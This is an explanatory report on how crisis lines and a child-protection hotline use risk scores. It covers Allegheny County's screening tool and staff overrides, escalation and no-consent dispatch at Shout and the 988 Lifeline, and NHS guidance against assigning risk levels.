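Walsh and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians preferred passive displays to pop-ups, though they accepted that they might overlook a passive display. A service could reserve pop-ups for the highest scores and show an icon for other flags.

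The first section's example of 1,000 conversations, 30 of them with imminent risk, gives a rough idea of the trade-off. The lower threshold produced 124 flags (27 correct) and the higher one about 50 (21 correct). Suppose that counsellors act on 42% of pop-ups and 4% of icons, the rates at which Vanderbilt's clinicians chose an assessment:

| Display | Pop-ups | Icons | People at imminent risk whose flag leads to action |
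|---|---|---|---|
| Icon for every flag | 0 | 124 | about 1 of 30 |
| Pop-up for every flag | 124 | 0 | about 11 of 30 |
| Pop-up above the higher threshold, icon above the lower one | 50 | 74 | about 9 of 30 |

Compared with a pop-up for every flag, the mixed display loses about two responses but avoids 74 pop-ups, 68 of them false. If those extra pop-ups lowered the share of all pop-ups that counsellors act on from 42% to below about 33%, counsellors would reach more people in danger with the mixed display.

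Such a fall is plausible because counsellors would see pop-ups more often than Vanderbilt's clinicians, who saw one about every six weeks. A counsellor who handles ten conversations in a shift would see more than one pop-up per shift if every flag produced one, and about one every two shifts with the mixed display. The starting rates would also differ on a crisis line. Counsellors would notice many of the 30 people even without a flag, and they might act on more of the pop-ups because each would concern someone they were already talking to.

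The pop-up could also go to someone other than the counsellor. Cerebral sends its flags to specialists whose job is to review them, so interrupting them does little harm. In a live chat, the supervisor could receive the pop-up while the counsellor sees only an icon and carries on writing. The supervisor would then need time to read the conversation before deciding whether to step in.

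## Allegheny County: overriding a risk score on a child-protection hotline

The child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, takes reports of child abuse and neglect, not calls from people thinking about suicide. Its staff see a risk score and can override it. A written safeguarding rule (one for protecting children and at-risk adults from harm) sets a default action for the highest scores and names who can make exceptions. Researchers have compared thousands of staff decisions with the scores, including some scores that were wrong. No crisis service discussed so far has published comparable evidence.

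### The score and the rule

Allegheny County includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents. State law requires the county to investigate every report that meets the law's definition of abuse. For other reports, which mostly allege neglect, hotline staff decide whether to investigate the family or close the report (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). The county calls each report a "referral", which means something else in crisis services. Since August 2016, staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help make these decisions.

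The developers analysed nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014, using 800 items of administrative data, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The data cover the children and adults named in a report and include earlier child-protection cases, criminal records, behavioural health treatment and, in the first version, welfare benefits. The tool uses these records, and staff have to weigh the caller's account of what happened.

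The first version contained two models. One estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the other estimated the chance of another report within two years if the county closed the current one. The software ranked each model's estimates and converted them to scores from 1 to 20, with 20 for the highest 5 percent. Staff saw only the highest score any child in the report received from either model, labelled low (1 to 9), medium (10 to 14) or high (15 to 20).

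A foster-care score of 18 or more for any child triggered a "mandatory screen-in", which required the county to investigate. A supervisor could still close the report, but had to document the reason for review (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*).

The county later dropped the model that predicted another report, because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. It also changed the rule, which by April 2024 worked as follows:

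| Score and ages | What staff see | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20, with a child under 16 | "High-risk protocol" instead of a number | Investigate |
| 1 to 12, with every child aged 7 or over | "Low-risk protocol" | Close the report |
| Anything else | A score from 1 to 20 | None |

Supervisors can override either default, and the department says they regularly do. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score, so it cannot influence the investigator's judgement of the home.

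### One report from call to decision

Suppose that a teacher rings in 2017 about a boy of 5 and his sister of 9, who keep arriving at school hungry and in dirty clothes. The call screener, the hotline worker who takes the report, asks what the teacher has seen and who lives in the home. The screener then looks up the family in the county's records, assesses the children's immediate safety and their future risk, and runs the tool. The scores in this invented case are:

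| Child | Another report | Foster care |
|---|---|---|
| Boy, 5 | 14 | 18 |
| Girl, 9 | 19 | 11 |

The screen shows 19, the highest of the four, and marks the report as a mandatory investigation because of the boy's foster-care score. If that score had been 17, the screen would still have shown 19 but without the mandatory label. The screener cannot tell from the display which child or which prediction produced the number.

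The screener learns that the mother's prison record is ten years old and that a grandmother moved in last month to look after the children, so he recommends closing the report. The supervisor can send the report back for more information, ask for a visit to fill gaps, let the default stand, or override the default with a written reason. If the county investigates, a different caseworker visits the home and has 60 days to finish.

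Two papers from the same team differ on when the screener sees the score. Cheng and colleagues describe screeners making a recommendation and then running the tool. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, describe screeners using the score to make the recommendation. The order could matter a great deal, because a screener who has already written down a view can compare it with the score, while one who sees a score of 19 first may look for reasons to agree with it.

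### When the screen showed the wrong score

For the first 17 months, a software fault made some live database searches return zero when the family did have a record, so the tool calculated scores from the wrong data. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to examine whether staff had followed the incorrect scores.

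They recalculated the scores with the correct data and compared reports that had shown staff similar numbers. If staff had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated these reports at the same rate, whatever the corrected score. For displayed scores of 11 to 15, the results were roughly:

| Corrected score | Reports that staff investigated | Investigations that led to services for the family |
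|---|---|---|
| Higher than the displayed score | Almost 60% | More than half |
| The same or lower | About 30% | 15% |

Staff therefore investigated many families whose risk the screen had understated. The investigators, who had not seen the score, often found that these families needed services. Staff did less well with overstated scores. Except in the highest band, they investigated families with overstated scores about as often as families with correct scores.

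Staff did not always follow the mandatory label either. They investigated 66% of reports that carried it, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. The nine-point gap is weak evidence that they recognised the mistakes, because wrongly labelled families had lower-risk records on average, and staff might have investigated fewer of them without noticing the label was wrong.

The study does not show that anyone noticed a faulty score. Staff could still open the correct records, and they had made these decisions without a score before 2016. If they had relied only on the records, their decisions would also have matched the corrected scores better than the displayed ones.

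Other results suggest that staff did not ignore the tool and that it changed which families the county investigated. Among reports whose corrected score made an investigation mandatory, the share that staff investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. The share of all reports investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for.

When the corrected score called for a mandatory investigation, staff were about as likely to investigate whether the screen had shown the label or a much lower score and no label. This is hard to reconcile with the rise to 71%. If the label had caused that rise, the rate should have been lower for reports that lost the label through the fault. Some of the groups may have been too small to show the difference.

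The recalculation could also have been biased in the staff's favour. It used later records, which might have named a different adult as the suspected abuser. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did. But if an investigation led to the change, the corrected score would partly reflect the decision to investigate.

### Racial gaps with and without staff decisions

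Black people make up 13.5% of the county's population, but more than half of the reports involve a Black child. Cheng and colleagues found that if the tool alone had decided whom to investigate, with a threshold score of 15, 71% of reported Black children and 51% of reported white children would have been investigated, a gap of 20 percentage points. When staff made the decisions using the tool, the gap was 9 points.

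In April 2022 the county told the researchers that some of their data contained errors and sent them a new set. The corrected results are in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
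| Tool alone, mandatory cases only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The main finding still held with the new data, since using the tool alone would have produced a wider gap than staff decisions did. The researchers had chosen 15 as the cut-off partly because it gave about the same number of investigations as staff decisions, but this was no longer true. Using the tool alone would have led to investigations of about 59% of these children, while staff investigated about 47%. A fairer comparison would use a cut-off between 15 and 18. The tool's gap is wider than the staff's at both scores, so it would probably be wider in between as well.

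The finding that the tool's decisions were more accurate than the staff's was also reversed. The tool led by 51.0% to 46.5% in the first analysis, but staff were slightly ahead in the second, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues now think neither result settles which is more accurate. A decision to investigate counted as correct if the child later entered foster care or was reported again within two months. But the decision itself affects both outcomes, because an investigation can lead to foster care and closing a report without one can make another report more likely.

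Rittenhouse and colleagues call the tool-only comparison "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They compared staff decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points, mostly among high-risk reports, where the default was to investigate. Two of the three researchers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, belonged to the team that developed the tool.

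The two findings are compatible, since staff with the tool could treat families more equally than either the tool alone or staff alone. The evidence that they treat families more equally than staff alone is weaker. In Stapleton and colleagues' data, the gap hardly changed when the county introduced the tool (7.8 points before and 7.1 after), and De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change either. Both studies covered only the tool's first version. The longer study includes later versions, but other changes may have contributed to its result. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) attributes a narrower gap to the tool together with "surrounding policy and practice changes".

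A smaller gap does not prove that more decisions were right. Part of the gap may reflect real differences in risk. If so, closing it completely would mean missing some children in danger or investigating some families unnecessarily.

### Why staff depart from the score

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. They found that four things influenced how far staff relied on the score: what they knew about the family that was missing from the tool's data, what they believed the tool could do, pressure from the organisation, and differences between what the tool predicted and what they were trying to assess.

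A screener who departs from the score may not think that its long-term prediction is wrong. The tool estimates the chance of foster care within two years, but a screener also has to decide whether a child is safe tonight and whether the allegation is serious. If a mother with a long criminal record forgets to pack her child's lunch, the score may be high even though the call describes nothing dangerous. A first report about a family with no records could produce a low score and still describe a child in immediate danger.

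Staff also judged old records differently from the tool. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), an account of the research by one of the team, describes a worker who searched a parent's criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and dismissed a ten-year-old prison term as irrelevant. Screeners who answered a survey for the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019) worried that the tool could not account for help that was already improving a family's situation. Half of them were confident that it assessed risk accurately.

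That survey found that most screeners understood how the score worked, but the screeners Kawakami and colleagues met a few years later did not know which data the tool used or how it weighed them. Some ran it again with slightly different data to find out. According to the county's summary of the study, some also felt pressure to agree with the score or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. An override rule can therefore discourage justified overrides as well as careless ones.

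### Arguments for and against overrides

The case for discretion depends on staff having information the model lacks. A caller may mention that a violent partner has moved out, or that a child has a fresh injury, before any database records it. Staff can also protect families from software faults, as they seem to have done in 2016 and 2017. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that this protection may depend on experience. Staff who start after a tool is introduced may never learn to judge the records without it.

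One argument against giving staff discretion is that their decisions were inconsistent. According to the department, before the county introduced the tool, staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. That comparison uses the tool's own scores to define risk, so it cannot show that staff were wrong in each case. Different screeners also treated similar families differently, and Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps varied less between workers after the county introduced the tool.

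Racial bias is another objection to staff discretion. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that before the tool was introduced, staff were 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child with the same risk of future maltreatment. Overriding a score can also add bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail hearings in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention.

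A randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado supports giving staff a score and leaving the decision to them. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that access to the score reduced racial gaps in investigations of low-risk children. Hospital admissions for child injuries also fell. Rittenhouse and colleagues suggest this was because the score let screeners concentrate on other important details of the allegation. Only 4% of the children in the Colorado county's system were Black, so the result on racial gaps may not apply to Allegheny.

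It is uncertain how often supervisors override the Allegheny tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply that staff closed 34% of the reports labelled mandatory. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives an agreement rate that implies 39%. Cheng and colleagues reported 21% of children, but their data, which the county later corrected, overstated the share of children investigated by about ten percentage points. The override rate for those years was therefore probably about a third.

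None of these studies shows whether the overrides were right. If a supervisor closes a report and the child never enters foster care, the child may have been safe, or an investigator might have found harm that nobody else saw. The county could learn more by running a blind review of a random sample of overrides and checking later reports and hospital records. In 2024 it planned to give screeners feedback on which kinds of override improved or weakened their decisions.

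### The tool in 2025 and 2026

The county appears to still be using the tool. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, and a July 2026 article by Rittenhouse and colleagues both describe it in the present tense. Neither gives recent override rates, and the display and rule may have changed since the county described them in April 2024.

In January 2023 the Associated Press' *Child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* reported that federal lawyers were examining whether the county's tool could lead to discrimination against families with disabilities. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy newsletter critical of such tools, describes the inquiry as still open in July 2026, with no public findings. It also reports that the federal government was offering $6 million in grants for predictive tools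 in child protection, including hotline tools.

### Applying the rule to a suicide crisis line

The part of Allegheny's rule that transfers best is that a screener can recommend an investigation at any score, but only a supervisor can cancel a mandatory one. A crisis service could similarly let counsellors raise a risk level immediately but require a second person's agreement to lower it from crisis. For the student in the first section, whose flatmate had taken away her pills, the counsellor would record that the flatmate was present and had the pills, and the supervisor would check this before the red flag disappeared.

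Supervisors would need time for these checks. In the first section's example, a service of Open Up's size had nine or ten false alarms a day. Checking all of them seems manageable, since Kawakami and colleagues watched two Allegheny supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about one every six minutes. But someone who has taken an overdose may not be able to wait six minutes, as a report about a family can. The approval rule should therefore never delay help, and the written reason for raising a level can wait until the conversation is over.

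A crisis line would need a different default action from Allegheny's, where a high score leads to a visit from a caseworker. Because most flags on a crisis line may be false, asking about safety or having a supervisor join the conversation would be a safer default than active rescue. Allegheny's low-risk default would also suit a crisis line poorly, because a low score early in a chat may mean only that nobody has asked about suicide.

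Allegheny's staff could correct wrong scores because they had a separate source of information. A crisis counsellor often reads the same messages as the software, so a misleading message can mislead both. But the counsellor can question the person at risk directly, while an Allegheny screener usually hears about the child from someone else.

The fault behind Allegheny's false zeros could recur on a crisis line if its dashboard counts unasked questions as "no". Allegheny's screeners could look up the missing record, but a counsellor can get the missing answer only by asking.

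## Shout and 988: deciding when to escalate or refer

A crisis counsellor who gets a worrying answer about a suicide plan can keep talking, bring in a supervisor, refer the person to another service or have the emergency services sent. Staff at Shout, a UK text service, and the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the US national crisis line, base this choice on the conversation. Neither service's published procedures make a risk score the reason for sending help.

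### Escalation at Shout

The charity Mental Health Innovations launched Shout in 2019, and anyone in the UK can text it free at any hour. Texters first receive an automatic reply with the terms of service and a question about what is wrong, then a volunteer takes over. Liu, Peach and colleagues (2021), in *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale*, describe the six stages that volunteers learn to follow: opening the conversation, building rapport, exploring the problem, identifying a goal, working out a plan and closing the conversation.

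Clinical supervisors oversee the volunteers. According to Mental Health Innovations, the supervisors work in shifts in the UK and New Zealand and assess risk in every conversation, so a case can be escalated even if the volunteer has not recognised the danger. If a texter has suicidal thoughts but is safe for now, the volunteer can work out a safety plan or suggest other services.

If someone's life is at imminent risk, Shout can start an active rescue. Shout's public descriptions don't give its criteria for imminent risk or identify who makes the final decision. At Crisis Text Line, supervisors rely on the emergency services to locate the texter during a rescue.

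Shout has worked with the local NHS mental health trust in Sussex since 2022. In four years it held almost 8,400 conversations there with more than 3,600 people, according to Mental Health Innovations. About 35% of the conversations mentioned suicide, and 121 led to an active rescue, which is 1.4% of all conversations or about 4% of those that mentioned suicide. The charity also counts more than 100 cases in which staff calmed the situation enough to avoid calling the emergency services. If the two counts don't overlap, staff settled nearly half of these serious cases without calling them.

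The charity does not report how many of the 121 texters agreed to the rescue, whether police or paramedics went, or how often they found the person. The total also combines two kinds of staffing, because Sussex switched from volunteers to mental health professionals in 2025. Shout now provides professionals in ten NHS regions. Comparing rescue rates before and after the switch could show whether professionals resolve more cases themselves, if the texters had similar problems in both periods.

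A referral may not bring help quickly. Mental Health Innovations analysed more than 65,000 Shout conversations that mentioned CAMHS, the NHS mental health services for children and adolescents. Texters described waiting months or years, and many who had been discharged said they were soon struggling again. A volunteer who refers a suicidal teenager to CAMHS still has to help them plan how to stay safe that night and during the wait.

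### Research on Shout conversations

Liu and colleagues analysed 271,445 Shout conversations from February 2018 to April 2020. They trained a language model for long texts to recognise the stage of a conversation and behaviours such as expressing distress, but not to predict suicide risk. The model was also trained to identify texters who had an autism diagnosis, were non-binary, or were aged 13 or under.

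The model was 88% accurate for stages, 95% for behaviours and 96% for groups of texters. The behaviours figure is less impressive than it looks because it covers six yes-or-no decisions per message. If each message showed only one behaviour, a program that never detected any would score 83%.

The researchers also left out 85,803 conversations that were unusually short or long. Very long conversations at Shout typically involve very high risk, so the results may not apply to the cases where a supervisor is most likely to step in.

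A later model, ToBERT, did predict a suicide risk level. In an article on Imperial's website, *Can artificial intelligence improve mental health support services?*, Ralton describes its predictions as accurate but gives no figures. The researchers published their paper in November 2024 and called the project a proof of concept. They suggested such a model could flag finished conversations for review or live ones for immediate action, and were seeking funding to support its use in real services.

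There is no clear evidence that Shout uses ToBERT, or any other risk model, during live conversations. In its 2026 account of its work in Sussex, the charity mentions "real-time analysis", but this tracks trends across many conversations to help the NHS plan services. The charity mentions only clinicians when it describes risk assessment.

### What 988 requires of its counsellors

The non-profit Vibrant Emotional Health uses federal money to run the 988 Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent crisis centres. Each centre writes its own procedures, which must meet the *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (June 2024). That version appears to be current. The Lifeline set the policy's next review for May 2026, but its *Research and Evaluation* web page still lists the 2024 version.

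Counsellors at 988 must ask everyone two questions, in their own words if they prefer: whether the person has thought about suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether the person has done anything to harm themselves today. A supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, recommends asking within about five minutes on the telephone, or five to seven messages into a chat or text conversation. Low and colleagues first tested their Crisis Text Line model after 28 messages, by which time a 988 counsellor should have the answers.

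If the person has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor assesses their desire to die, intent, capability to act and any "buffers", such as supportive friends or reasons for living. If the person has done something to harm themselves, the counsellor finds out whether a suicide attempt is under way.

The guide defines risk as imminent when staff believe that the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future unless somebody acts. Unlike Crisis Text Line's criteria, it gives no limit in hours. Christopher Drapeau (2024), Vibrant's director of research, notes in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* that counsellors may judge the same situation differently and that the Lifeline still has to clarify what "a very short time frame" means.

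Even when the risk is imminent, counsellors must look for the least invasive response that can keep the person safe. A man sitting on a ledge might agree to climb down and wait with his brother. If he needs someone to come to him, the counsellor should consider a mobile crisis team of mental health workers before asking for police or paramedics. If emergency services have to go, the counsellor should try to get the man's agreement first.

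Sending emergency services without consent is a last resort. The policy requires the counsellor to request help, with or without consent, when a person at imminent risk remains unable or unwilling to take steps to stay safe, or when an attempt is already under way.

Lifeline centres must have a supervisor available whenever they are open, and a colleague of the same rank does not count. The Lifeline considers it ideal for counsellors to get a supervisor's approval before requesting emergency services, but lets each centre decide whether to require it. Allegheny County, by contrast, requires a supervisor's approval for overrides.

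A supervisor must review every request for emergency services afterwards, ideally within 72 hours, including requests the person in crisis agreed to. The review form covers the quality of the assessment, the attempts to get consent and any less invasive options that staff could have tried. These reviews can identify unnecessary dispatches, but not cases in which a counsellor should have sent help and did not.

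After a counsellor requests emergency help, the centre must try to confirm that it reached the person, for example by staying on the line until the crew arrives or by calling the local emergency call centre. If the crew fails to make contact, staff can ring the person, ask a friend to check or ask the police to keep trying.

The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers* (2025) require centres to offer two follow-up conversations to anyone who has had suicidal thoughts in the past 24 hours. The first should take place 24 to 72 hours after the original contact, and staff must try at least three times to reach the person. Centres also keep a list of services for referrals, and people can decline a referral. Centres must be able to hand a caller over directly to another service.

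The same standards forbid centres from managing heavy demand by triaging people according to risk or delaying immediate support. That appears to rule out ordering a queue by risk, as Crisis Text Line does. A 988 centre could still use software to remind a counsellor who had not asked both required questions.

### How often 988 sends emergency services

Fewer than 2% of calls to 988 involve emergency services, and more than half of those dispatches have the caller's consent, according to the 988 Lifeline's answer to a frequently asked question. It does not give the period or the counts behind these figures. The most detailed data are in Drapeau's paper, and the largest set covers nearly two million calls from the fiscal years 2020 to 2023:

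| Dispatch | Calls | Share of all calls | Share of dispatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| With consent | 16,779 | 0.85% | 43% |
| Without consent | 16,402 | 0.83% | 42% |
| Person not found, consent unclear | 5,578 | 0.28% | 14% |
| Total | 38,759 | 1.97% | 100% |

In these data, most dispatches had the caller's consent only if we exclude people the crews could not find. Between 0.8% and 1.1% of all calls led to a dispatch without consent, depending on how many of the people not found had agreed. At a separate group of back-up centres, which take calls that local centres cannot answer, 1.7% of calls led to a dispatch, and 52% of those dispatches had consent.

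Under the current guide, "without consent" covers people who are medically unable to agree, such as a caller who has lost consciousness, as well as people who refuse help. The guide counts only police, firefighters and medical crews as emergency services, so a mobile crisis team that visits someone against their wishes would not appear in the dispatch rate.

Critics object to calculating the dispatch rate from all 988 contacts, because many people contact the service about something other than suicide. Mad in America, an online magazine critical of psychiatry, said that about one in ten callers with suicidal feelings faced coercive intervention. That matches the result of dividing a 2% dispatch rate by 20%, the share of people who typically called about such feelings. But the 2% includes dispatches that callers agreed to. Counting only dispatches without consent gives 4% to 6% of callers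 with suicidal feelings, or about one in 20. This is still a rough estimate, because some dispatches follow calls from worried relatives or friends.

Practice may also differ between centres. In a 2007 sample of four centres, the dispatch rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% of calls. Some centres may have received more callers in danger, but the Lifeline concluded that they also differed in how they defined imminent risk or responded to it.

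Drapeau warns that centres recorded cases inconsistently. Many stopped reporting after the Lifeline ended an extra payment for the data, and only 20 centres in the main set were still reporting at the end, down from as many as 92. The data also do not show how often police attended, as CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* points out.

### When the person is a child

Suppose a 12-year-old girl texts that her stepfather hits her, but says she has never thought about suicide. Software that measures only suicide risk could correctly rate the conversation as low risk. The counsellor would still have to escalate it, because safeguarding covers abuse and neglect as well as suicide.

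In the UK, the Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations share sensitive information without consent when this is necessary to protect someone under 18 from neglect or harm. This applies if the child cannot consent, if the organisation cannot reasonably be expected to obtain consent, or if asking for it would make the child harder to protect. In England, the local authority must make enquiries if it has reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering significant harm.

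The table sets out who may share information at the services discussed so far. The third row gives the general legal position in England.

| Who shares it | With whom | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Shout volunteer | Clinical supervisor | Supervisors oversee every conversation |
| Shout | Emergency services | Imminent risk to life |
| A helpline in England, about a child | Police or the local authority's children's services | Need to protect the child from harm, without consent if necessary |
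| Sahar volunteer and supervisor, in Israel | Police or the online child protection bureau | High probability of a suicide attempt within hours or days |
| 988 centre | Emergency services | Imminent risk or an attempt under way, with consent if possible |
| 988 centre | Funders and others outside the Lifeline | Consent |

Staff may not know that they are talking to a child, because Shout is anonymous and only about 14% of texters in Liu and colleagues' data completed the survey that asked their age. The charity wanted to know about children aged 13 and under for safeguarding reasons, so the researchers included this group in their model, which they designed to estimate how many such children use the service. A guess based on writing style would be a poor reason to disclose a particular child's details, and a counsellor can ask how old the texter is.

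Telling a parent may be the quickest way to get pills out of a bedroom, but it can put the child in more danger. In the example, the stepfather might answer a call to the family home. The 988 Lifeline's *Why Might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Utilize Police?* (2024) similarly warns that a police visit may provoke a hostile reaction at home for LGBTQ+ young people whose parents don't know about their sexuality or gender identity. Before contacting the family, a counsellor should ask the child which adults are safe to tell. Shout's public descriptions don't explain when it would contact a parent.

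### The dispute over intervention without consent

The 988 rule on active rescue comes from a study that found counsellors were doing too little. As Drapeau recounts, researchers listened to calls to an earlier US crisis network in 2003 and 2004 and found 33 suicide attempts in progress. Emergency services went to only six of them. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counsellor did not try to start a rescue. The Lifeline wrote its guidelines in response. In a 2012 study of eight Lifeline centres, emergency services went to 77% of attempts in progress.

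The Lifeline defends intervention without consent by arguing that suicidal people are usually ambivalent, and that someone who calls a suicide prevention line probably has some wish to live. Acute distress can also stop a person from seeing alternatives to suicide, and psychosis, alcohol or drugs may further impair judgement. Drapeau told CBS News that somebody has to respond when a caller has been injured in a suicide attempt, and that he doubted services could completely stop intervening without consent.

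This defence is strongest for a caller who has taken an overdose and is becoming confused. It is weaker for one who is alert, has not acted and refuses help, because the counsellor is then predicting what the caller will do.

There is encouraging evidence that 988 helps people. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) describes a survey of 437 adults who had used the service, in which 88% said it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. It also cites a study that found 11% fewer suicides than expected among people aged 15 to 34 between July 2022 and December 2024, with larger reductions in the ten states where use of 988 had grown most. But almost all 988 calls end without a dispatch, so these results mainly concern ordinary conversations and don't show whether sending help without consent saves lives.

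Critics' first concern is police involvement. In its own statement, the Lifeline acknowledges that police encounters can injure or kill people in a mental health crisis and that the danger is greater for Black, Indigenous, disabled and LGBTQ+ people. It also calls the effectiveness of a police response to suicide risk "questionable".

Interviews with people who have received such responses support part of the criticism. *Availability and consumer experience of mental health crisis services in Australia*, a review, found that people described the police response as overwhelmingly negative and their experiences with specialist mental health crisis teams as mostly positive. Participants in *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care* had met both hostile and kind police officers and mostly spoke well of ambulance crews. These accounts cannot show how common each experience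 is, but they are stronger evidence for sending health workers instead of police than for sending nobody.

The effect of forced hospital treatment on suicide risk is harder to assess. Emily Krebs, a suicide researcher at Fordham University, told Mad in America that it can increase the risk. According to the Lifeline's research page, suicide risk is highest in the week after a patient leaves inpatient care. Neither point establishes whether the treatment itself raises the risk, because hospitals admit people who are already in danger, and some would have been at high risk without the admission. The financial cost is more certain, since patients in the United States may have to pay for the ambulance and the hospital stay and may lose wages. This can make things worse for someone whose crisis is partly about money.

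The third objection is that people who fear a forced intervention will not call or will hide how they feel. In an April 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults by Pew and Ipsos, which Drapeau cites, 41% were concerned that 988 would send the police, and 40% that they would have to go to hospital. Participants in *Trustworthy Crisis Mental Health Care* also described possible police involvement as a considerable fear and a reason for distrust. In a survey reported by Mad in America, 20 of 43 people named police intervention or violence as a risk of calling a hotline.

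Trans Lifeline, a US peer-support hotline for transgender people, does not call the authorities without a caller's consent. In *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?*, it reports that countless callers would not discuss even everyday matters without that promise. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) criticises what it calls a "pipeline" from hotlines to police and psychiatric hospitals. These reports are good evidence that some people avoid other hotlines, but they don't show how many. Despite such fears, 988 received 11.5% more contacts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, though the people most afraid of the police may not be among those contacting it.

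Krebs accepts that some callers may die under a consent-only policy, but believes it would save more lives by encouraging others to call. Suppose sending help without consent prevents 50 deaths. If fear of such visits also keeps people from calling 988, and more than 50 of them die when a conversation could have saved them, sending help without consent causes more deaths than it prevents. Nobody has measured either number. Pew notes that 988 centres lack good data on what happens to people after a call. Comparing 988 with Trans Lifeline would not show which policy saves more lives, because different people choose to call each service.

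A counsellor's workload could affect the decision too. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that a counsellor with 40 calls waiting may send emergency services sooner in order to answer the next one. A red flag on the screen could add to that pressure, especially if the counsellor expects blame for ignoring it.

### ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature that alerts someone the user has chosen if the chatbot detects a serious safety risk, according to NPR. NPR's article does not mention any human review before the alert goes out, so it is unclear whether Trusted Contact has an equivalent of Shout's clinical supervisor. The user consents in advance, and the alert goes to the chosen contact instead of the emergency services. But the feature works only if the user has already set it up, and NPR's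 journalists had trouble finding it. When one of them asked ChatGPT about it, the chatbot at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, said that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others and may be reluctant to name a contact.

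## Official rules on risk levels and human oversight

England's official clinical guidance tells mental health staff to stop sorting people into risk levels, whether software or a person assigns the level. Laws in the European Union, the UK and the United States regulate the software, and their requirements depend partly on how much real control staff have over its output.

### What NICE and NHS England advise

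The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidelines for health and care services. Its guideline *Self-harm* (2022) tells staff not to use risk assessment tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who can leave hospital. It also tells them not to use "global risk stratification", which means giving a person one overall risk level of low, medium or high, for any of these purposes. The guideline tells staff to assess what the person needs and how to keep them safe, now and in the long term.

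The committee behind the guideline agreed that the tools cannot predict accurately, so a service that relied on them could turn away people who then harm themselves. It also objected that levels make risk look fixed, although a person's risk changes. The committee judged that the harms outweighed the benefit of giving staff a quick way to communicate.

NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, published in April 2025, calls the continued use of fixed risk levels "unacceptable" and asks organisations to remove them from their record systems. It says staff who are worried about someone should tell colleagues how worried they are and over what period, for example that they are very concerned about the person's safety today.

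NHS England's main evidence is what it calls the "low-risk paradox". Of the 17 people who die by suicide each day in the UK, five are in contact with mental health services, and staff rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact. A low rating is therefore poor evidence of safety. But this does not show that ratings are uninformative, because the four-in-five figure depends on how many patients are rated low.

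Suppose staff rate 95,000 of 100,000 patients as low or no risk, and 100 patients die by suicide, 80 of them from the low group. The death rate is 0.08% in the low group and 0.4% among the other 5,000, nearly five times as high. The ratings would identify a group at higher risk, but a service that offered extra help only to that group would leave out four of every five people who died.

NHS England also says that many people who act on suicidal impulses had no plan or intention even minutes beforehand. A crisis line that requires a plan, means and a time frame would not classify such a person as being at imminent risk until the impulse came.

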